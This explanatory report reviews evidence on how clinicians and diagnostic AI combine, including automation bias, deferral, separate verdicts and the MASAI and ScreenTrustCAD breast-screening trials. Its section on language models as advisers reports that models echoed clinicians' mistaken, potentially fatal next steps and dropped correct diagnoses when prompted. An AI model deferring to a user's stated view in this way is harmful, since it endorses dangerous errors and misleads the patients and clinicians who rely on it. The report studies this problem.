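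When one of the two is more accurate, the combination has to beat the better one, so settling just over half of their disagreements correctly may not be enough. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, with independent errors, they disagree on 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The clinician must then settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly to improve on the AI. Improving on both is therefore easiest when their accuracy is comparable. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments that also found such improvement more likely when the human and the AI have similar ability.

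The theorem counts all errors alike, which is an important limitation for screening. The rule of recalling a woman only if both readers flag her satisfies both conditions. It clears every woman the readers disagree about, and about 98% of those women are healthy. In the example above, it classifies 99.5% of all women correctly, more than any of the other rules, but it finds only 38 cancers where one reader alone would find 48. A screening programme would need to check the two conditions separately for women with and without cancer.

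### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues then looked for complementarity in data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Final decision | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 248 of 507 (49%) |
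| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 142 of 256 (55%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 83 of 97 (86%) |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 786 of 1,510 (52%) |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 520 of 931 (56%) |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 668 of 1,154 (58%) |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 1,781 of 2,572 (69%) |

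The three results in bold showed complementarity. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, and the accuracy of the final decisions fell between the two.

The spinal X-ray study, in which orthopaedic surgeons looked for fractures, comes closest to equal accuracy and had by far the largest gain. The surgeons and the AI disagreed on 34% of decisions, almost exactly the rate that independent errors would produce, and the surgeons settled 86% of those disagreements correctly. Contrary to the theorem's assumption, they sometimes changed answers that the AI shared. They abandoned a correct shared answer in 16 decisions and corrected a wrong one in 10. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem that allows for such changes, but requires the gains from settling disagreements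 to outweigh any net loss from overturning shared answers. The X-ray study used only 12 different images, so it's weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

Campagner and colleagues blame the four failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that clinicians overrode the AI too often. Across the four studies, clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI answer 169 times and kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was correct 1,339 times. In each study, they would have made fewer errors by always accepting the AI's answer.

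Clinicians may not do the same with a real product. The AI was simulated in all four failures but real in two of the three successes, and a clinician has less reason to trust a simulated system. Campagner and colleagues also say they did not design the analysis as a controlled test.

### Broken legs

An AI that is usually right can still make an error that is obvious to someone who knows one more fact. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it. Similarly, in breast screening, a radiologist might know that a suspicious distortion is a scar from last year's operation.

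Such "broken leg" cases are a common reason for keeping a human involved, but they make the pair more accurate than either alone only if the clinician can recognise them without too often mistaking other cases for them. In the knee MRI study, clinicians chose their own answer over the AI's 440 times. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so overriding the AI caused more errors than it prevented.

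Guo and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a human could add to an AI. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows from past data how often each combination of human and AI answers turns out to be right. The human's value is the best average result this decision-maker could get from seeing both answers, minus the best average result from seeing only the AI's.

This value can be zero even when the human is accurate and independent. The two readers in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time. If half the patients are ill, and each reader is as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones, then a patient they disagree about has a 50% chance of being ill. An ideal decision-maker who sees only the two diagnoses can do no better than guess in these cases, so final accuracy stays at 80%. To improve it, the human has to supply more information, such as how sure they are or what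 they know about the patient's history.

People may fail to use helpful information even when an AI's prediction reflects it. Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. A flickering face was a good clue that people had largely missed and the AI had used well. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people use the clue better, but they still gained much less from it than the AI did. The task wasn't medical, so the result is only weak evidence of how far clinicians would fall short.

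### Why no fixed rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed rule for turning a human's and an AI's probabilities into a yes or no is guaranteed to be more accurate than either alone. This includes averaging the probabilities and trusting whichever of the two is more confident. The result holds even if both readers, human and AI, are calibrated, meaning that of all the patients to whom a reader gives a 90% chance of disease, 90% have it. Unless the rule almost always follows the same reader, there are situations in which it is less accurate than either of them.

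The following example uses the method of their proof. Consider these 32 patients:

| Patients | AI's probability of disease | Human's probability of disease | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 100% | Ill |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Ill |

Suppose an AI and a human assess the same 32 patients, and both are calibrated. The AI gives 30 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 27 of them are. The human gives five patients a 40% chance, and two of them are ill. For another 32 patients, the AI's and the human's probabilities are swapped, so the two are equally accurate overall, and each alone makes five errors in 64 patients. Six patients get 90% from one reader and 40% from the other, and all six are healthy. Averaging gives them a 65% chance of being ill, so it makes six errors. Trusting the more confident reader also makes six errors.

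The 90% estimate is correct on average but badly wrong for the patients to whom the other reader gives 40%. Neither reader could know this from their own record. A hospital that had kept both readers' past estimates and the eventual diagnoses would see that patients given 90% by one reader and 40% by the other were healthy. It could then classify all 64 patients correctly.

Campagner and colleagues describe Peng and colleagues' theorem as showing that a rule for combining human and AI judgments usually can't achieve complementarity if it considers only the overall accuracy of each. The theorem is broader than that, because it covers rules that use a separate probability for each patient. But it is about what a rule can guarantee, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also doesn't cover a third reader who looks at the image again and so brings in new information. The theorem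 treats missed disease and false alarms as equally bad, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether other ways of scoring errors would change the result.

The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated reader can safely overrule the other when completely certain, but not when only 95% sure. A hospital could therefore let one reader make the decisions and ask the other to step in only for obvious mistakes.

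Two conditions that the theorem does not assume can allow a human and an AI together to be more accurate than either alone. The first is that their errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 uses this condition to show that a majority vote of jurors is more accurate than a single juror if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure independence between a human and an AI. The second condition is having data on how the two perform on the same cases. A hospital can collect this data, but separate accuracy figures for the AI and the radiologists are not enough.

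### Passing uncertain cases to a human

A service can also use data on both readers to decide which cases need a human. In the simplest method, the AI declines to answer when it is unsure, but an image that is too blurred for the AI may be just as hard for the radiologist. Learning to defer, which *DeferredSeg* (2026) traces to Madras and colleagues, also accounts for how well the human is likely to do.

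In one common version, developers leave the diagnostic AI unchanged and train a second model to choose whether the AI or a human decides each case. They train it on past cases with the AI's answer, the human's answer and the correct diagnosis. It learns to pass a case to the human when the AI's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a margin that accounts for the human's time. Suppose the AI has an 8% chance of being wrong about an image, a radiologist has a 3% chance, and the hospital treats the radiologist's time as equivalent to two percentage points of error. The radiologist should then read the image, because the difference of five percentage points is greater than two.

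In deferral, unlike double reading, either the AI or the human decides each case, so the human doesn't have to read them all. The second model chooses which one decides. When the two would have disagreed, it has to choose the one that would be right, without seeing the human's verdict. Deferral can be more accurate than either alone only if the AI is better at some identifiable kinds of case and the human is better at others. If the AI is at least as good at every kind, passing cases to the human doesn't improve accuracy.

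*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays for which radiologists had estimated the probability of various findings, with and without an AI's help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A model that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

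Sun and colleagues then added a third option of passing the case to a radiologist along with the AI's answer. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with the AI deciding alone on about 62% of cases. The choice of reader depended mainly on the disease. The best models for making this choice did not use the X-ray, and adding general image features made them worse.

Adding a third option that was only 92.3% accurate produced a surprisingly large gain, given that choosing between the other two produced none. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-option model had overfitted, learning quirks of a small dataset. They also merged the answers of up to ten radiologists into one, so they didn't test the method on any individual doctor. The method also did better than any single option on two larger sets of X-rays, but there they had to simulate both the AI's answers and its effect on the radiologists. The result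 therefore needs confirmation with real radiologists and many more images.

In mammography, the simplest form of deferral is to clear examinations with low AI suspicion scores and have radiologists read the rest. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several versions of this on 122,969 Norwegian examinations that the AI had scored from 1 to 10. Double reading by radiologists had found 61 cancers per 10,000 examinations. Clearing scores of 1 to 5 and having two radiologists read the rest would have halved the number of examinations radiologists had to read and found 60 cancers per 10,000. Clearing scores of 1 to 9 would have reduced the number of cancers detected to 53 per 10,000.

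An AI can, however, give a low score without being confident in it. Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, therefore used an AI that estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI cleared a woman if it was confident that the probability was below a set threshold, and recalled her if it was confident that the probability was above it. Two radiologists read the other mammograms.

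The researchers tested this on 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht in the Netherlands, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. Radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of them, and *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that cancer detection and recall were similar to those of ordinary double reading. This kind of deferral would therefore have saved work without making the programme noticeably more accurate.

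Accepting the AI's decisions on the other 38.1% is blind reliance, and deferral doesn't protect patients when the AI is confident and wrong. Healthcare in Europe describes a 52-year-old woman whose cancer the AI would have missed in one version of the method, although radiologists had recalled her after arbitration. She was the only such case among the cancers found at screening, but the data included just 34 interval cancers, too few to show reliably how often the AI would confidently clear a cancer that radiologists also miss. One of the researchers said "We're not there yet" in an RSNA press release about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms, but she thought the uncertainty measure and quality control could eventually make it possible.

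## What happens when clinicians see the AI's answer before deciding?

In experiments, AI advice usually makes people more accurate, but often leaves them less accurate than the AI alone. A clinician with AI advice should, in principle, be able to do better than this, because together they have more information than either has alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results below are effect sizes, meaning the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect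 and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

For a hospital where a doctor will always make the decision, the first row shows that the doctor will probably do better with the AI's help. A hospital that could let the AI decide alone needs the second row, which shows that the combination does worse on average. The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) for tasks that involve choosing from a fixed set of options, as most diagnosis does. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

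Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, show how the result can change with the person's ability. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes.

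The meta-analysis gives no clear prediction for an AI and a clinician of comparable accuracy. It has no separate category for near ties, and the effect changes sign somewhere between the last two rows of the table. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination when the two are close, because one of two equally good readers will usually score a little higher by luck, and the combination has to beat that score. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and sampling error explains only about 2% of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular clinic.

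Studies limited to medicine have found similar results. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. According to their abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits from working with AI. However, they usually measured short-term task performance, and few measured patient outcomes.

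### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an experiment on this bias in which Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. These categories are a standard way to describe breast findings and help doctors choose the next step. Each mammogram came with a category that the researchers presented as an AI's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

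Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

Experience therefore gave only partial protection, although the very experienced group had just five radiologists. The fall to 45.5% compares cases with correct suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so it doesn't measure the harm from using AI. The radiologists might have found some of the cases with wrong suggestions hard without any suggestion. The overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. With wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, as in the main part of the experiment, those two accuracy figures give an average of 71%. With wrong suggestions in 5% of cases, they would give 80%.

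In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors treat an AI's advice differently from a colleague's. They gave eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled it as an AI's in half the experiment and as an experienced radiologist's in the other half. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

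Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were just as likely to make a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice from either source. The radiologists performed 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors performed 38% better. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

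Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but some may simply have found those cases difficult, because nobody in the experiment read the X-rays without advice. The evidence is stronger that the advice had much the same effect whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, so replacing an AI adviser with a human one would not remove the problem. This also matters for ordinary double reading in places such as Skåne, where the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion.

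Before the current AI systems, many American breast screening clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. It was supposed to work as a second pair of eyes, but RSNA notes that several studies found it could make radiologists' performance worse. Radiologists had to dismiss the false marks and still search the unmarked areas for cancers the software had missed. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but radiologists using an AI adviser still have to do both.

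### Telling good advice from bad

Clinicians can also pay too little attention to an AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, presented by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", giving the AI's output less weight than it deserved. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure. When its output was uncertain, it made the radiologists perform worse.

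When radiologists and an AI are equally accurate, changing how much the radiologists trust the AI would not by itself help those who follow bad advice or those who ignore good advice, because always siding with the same reader leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose a clinician and an AI, like the independent readers in the earlier example, are each right 80% of the time. If the clinician accepts 70% of the advice that would correct a mistake and 30% of the advice that would cause one, accuracy rises to 86.4%. The gain comes entirely from telling good advice from bad. If the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinician, accepting more of its advice can help even without this skill.

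Some doctors do have the skill to use an AI's diagnosis well. In the study *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists watched 504 short videos of growths in the bowel and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later, they watched the same videos with an AI's diagnosis on the screen, and their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

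Correct advice from the AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while incorrect advice cut those odds by nearly half. The endoscopists could tell correct advice from incorrect partly because the AI's answer changed as the video played. They took the AI to be confident if it kept the same diagnosis throughout, and hesitant if it kept failing to give one. The AI was right 91% of the time when they judged its confidence to be very high and 67% of the time when they judged it to be very low. Endoscopists who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 89% of the very high-confidence cases and 28% of the very low-confidence ones.

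The study's claim that the endoscopists and the AI together outperformed either alone is less secure, because it depends on how to count videos for which the AI gave no clear answer. If those count as errors, the AI was right 72.9% of the time, and the combination beat it easily. Without those videos, the AI was right 84.9% of the time, above the endoscopists' 80.2% on the full set. The first way of counting matches the figures for colorectal lesions in Campagner and colleagues' table, one of their three examples of complementarity. Some of the improvement could also have come from seeing the videos a second time, because the session with advice always came last.

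The 10 experts gained much less from seeing the AI's answer than the 11 less experienced endoscopists, and wrong advice harmed them more. The experts may have been cautious, since they were more willing to accept a mistaken warning of an adenoma. Removing a harmless growth during a colonoscopy is usually safer than leaving a dangerous one.

### Keeping the verdicts separate

If clinicians have trouble telling good AI advice from bad, a service could have them judge cases without seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with a form of double reading in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen any AI advice, decides.

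The researchers tested this on 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two from the colonoscopy study. The others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they worked out what every possible pair of people would have decided with the AI, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

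In every dataset, keeping the AI's and clinicians' verdicts separate was more accurate than showing clinicians the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3. Separate verdicts were 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. They were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

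The first person and the AI disagreed in a third of cases, and the difference arose in those cases. The last row of this table is calculated from the two above it.

| | Share of all cases | Right in the end, with AI advice | Right in the end, with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |
| All disagreements | 34% | 52% | 62% |

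People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. Overall, they settled 52% of the disagreements correctly, barely better than chance. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often when it was right.

But when the AI was wrong, the second person was right less than half the time. The cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people, so a fresh opinion often confirmed the AI's mistake. When the AI has missed a disease, a doctor who sees its answer and stubbornly disagrees may therefore protect the patient better than a fresh opinion would.

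Separate verdicts were usually more accurate even when people saw reasons for the AI's answer, such as highlighted words or parts of an image. In 16 further comparisons that included such explanations, separate verdicts were clearly more accurate in 11, about as accurate in two, and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly only 51% of the time, so asking a second person was little better than chance.

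The separate verdicts also took more labour, because a second person had to look at 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while each advised decision took only one person. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a person, and a fairer test would also give the advised clinicians a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The results also depended on the tiebreaker. A weak one made the procedure less accurate than advice, and a strong one improved it by 5.6 to 17 points, with the largest gains where the first person was weak.

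In the datasets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, using separate verdicts reduced the shortfall but did not always eliminate it. This result comes from a recalculation of past experiments that counts every error equally. Missed cancers matter more than false alarms in breast screening, so the more relevant result there is that using separate verdicts identified more of the true positives in all 10 datasets, though it identified more of the true negatives in only half.

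Liu and colleagues' review found that clinicians benefited more from seeing the AI's output along with the case than from making their own diagnosis first and then seeing it. The table above suggests this is because people are slow to give up an answer once they have committed to it. Asking for their diagnosis first keeps it independent, but much of the AI's advice is then wasted. Clinicians can still diagnose first without that waste if someone else settles any disagreement with the AI.

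### Learning when to trust the AI

People in these experiments may have used AI badly because they had no chance to learn how. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a version in which people found out the correct answers.

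When people received this feedback, the combination of person and AI slightly outperformed the better of the two alone, with an effect of +0.12. Without feedback, the combination did slightly worse, with an effect of −0.17. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers, with effects of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only if people can find out which ones to believe.

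None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those 10 could explain the difference. Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory than in a screening programme, where a missed cancer can go undiscovered for years. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or unreliable feedback. Hospitals could avoid this problem by training radiologists on past cases with known outcomes, using the same AI they will have in the clinic.

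### Language models as advisers

Most of this evidence concerns software that gives a label or a score. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can instead discuss a written case, suggest several diagnoses and answer questions. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of different ways for clinicians to work with a language model, argues that the basic difficulty remains. It says the models now diagnose well enough alone that poor collaboration with clinicians may be a key obstacle to their use.

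In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, assessors scored decisions on five cases. Physicians alone averaged 29.0, the language model alone 33.8, and physicians with the model 33.6. Physicians did much better with the model's help, but no better than the model alone. Five cases in one branch of medicine can't establish a general rule, though Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI was stronger than the humans.

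Conversation also creates a problem, because the clinician's opinion can influence the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models. They ran some models in several settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version diagnosed each case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and an instruction to do its own analysis.

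On average, the models included the correct diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, and 5.4 points less often when the clinician's list left it out. Some of the gain was probably copying. The loss varied widely by model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues had doctors grade the clinician's mistaken next steps by the harm they could cause. On average, the models repeated 32% of the mistakes that could have led to death. Keeping only the recommendations a model made in more than half of 20 runs reduced this to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped.

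These simulations involved no real patients or live conversations, but they show that an AI's agreement is weak support for a diagnosis the clinician has already suggested to it. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a language model should describe the case and withhold the suspected diagnosis until the model has answered.

### Loss of skill

Using an AI adviser every day might also change how well clinicians perform without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. It measured how often experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in procedures done without AI, before and after their centres began using AI routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the study and the objections to it.

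This is what one would expect if the endoscopists had come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational and other explanations are possible. The patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which also affects detection. Only 19 endoscopists took part. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the endoscopists had lost skill.

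Margondai and colleagues treat the result as early, contested evidence. They compare it with evidence from earlier technologies, including reviews of classroom studies in which pupils who used calculators became better at solving problems. The comparison with aviation is less reassuring, because pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Those skills are closer than manual flying to the ones a radiologist needs to catch an AI's mistake.

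If clinicians do lose skill, comparisons between AI and radiologists will go out of date even if the software stays the same, because the radiologists in them mostly learned to read images without AI. Keeping radiologists' verdicts separate from the AI's would at least give them regular practice at reading unaided. Nobody has yet shown how much practice they need, or whether reading only the cases an AI passes on would be enough.

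## What have the breast screening studies found?

Laboratory experiments can show how clinicians respond to an AI's answer, but people running a screening programme also need to know how many cancers it will find and miss when it uses the AI on ordinary women. Several large studies have measured this, but they used the AI in different roles, so a good result for one role doesn't automatically support another.

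### One radiologist for most women

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. According to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and all but 172 took part. A computer assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in.

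In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, two radiologists read each mammogram that Transpara 1.7 gave its top score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others.

The AI also advised the radiologists, who saw its score before they read the images. For scores of 8 to 10, they could then switch on marks around suspicious areas. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the score to influence the radiologists, a bias that others try to prevent. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that a mammogram is low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is high-risk.

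They also feared that single reading would miss cancers, so they planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. It was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

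| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 an hour, the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women.

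### What "12% fewer interval cancers" means

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these are the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported this as 12% fewer interval cancers, under a headline about fewer missed cases.

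The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The two groups differed by only 11 cases among almost 106,000 women. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 41% of the time. The confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The trial does establish that the AI-supported method is non-inferior. Before it began, the researchers decided to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, and the whole confidence interval is below that limit. To show superiority, which Lång and colleagues had planned as a secondary test, the whole interval would have had to be below 1.00. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, accordingly describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant, although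 it also takes the trial as confirming that AI-supported reading has a future in screening.

The result narrowly met the non-inferiority margin, a 20% rise in interval cancers. Lång and colleagues set that margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A programme that would accept only a 15% rise could not call this result non-inferior, because the confidence interval extends to an 18% rise.

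A larger trial could settle whether the reduction is real. If the two rates stayed the same as in MASAI, the trial would need about 560,000 women, more than five times as many as MASAI had, for the confidence interval to exclude a ratio of 1.

The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers. In that group, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group; 38 were larger than 2 cm or otherwise locally advanced, compared with 48; and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. The three comparisons are also not independent, because a large, invasive tumour of an aggressive subtype counts in all of them.

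### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, a statistically significant increase. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that it was higher at every level of breast density, including extremely dense breasts, where it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

However, sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity even though the woman gets treatment she didn't need.

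If the AI group had the same 82 interval cancers but not the 76 extra cancers found at screening, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%. So nearly two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

The types of cancer give some idea of how many were worth finding. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not broken out of the ducts or lobules where they began. Doctors worry most about overdiagnosing low-grade in situ cancers, and the AI and control groups each had three of these. But among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the slowest-growing grade, with 67 in the control group and 100 in the AI group.

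If the AI leads to earlier diagnosis, fewer women should have advanced cancers at later screens. Hernström and colleagues say longer follow-up is needed to confirm this. At the first screen, the two groups had similar numbers of tumours larger than 2 cm (44 with AI and 48 without).

MASAI also can't separate the effect of sending most mammograms to one reader from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks. All the mammograms were read at one unit in Malmö, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and all the images came from one model of machine. The unit recalled only about 2% of women even without AI, so a programme with a much higher recall rate might get different results. Even so, Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

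### AI in place of a radiologist

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI each read every mammogram without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her images and decided whether to recall her.

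After the screening, the researchers worked out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion, and what had happened to those women. They did not assign women to different kinds of screening.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
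| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased cancer detection by 4%, with a confidence interval from almost no change to a 9% increase. It gave the radiologists 868 more flagged cases to discuss but led to slightly fewer recalls. Adding the AI as a third reader found the most cancers but required nearly 50% more discussions than ordinary double reading and did not reduce the number of initial readings.

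The AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists and would have led to 47% fewer recalls. Both approaches found the same 227 cancers, but the AI also flagged 19 women with cancer whom both radiologists had cleared, and it cleared 23 women with cancer whom at least one radiologist had flagged.

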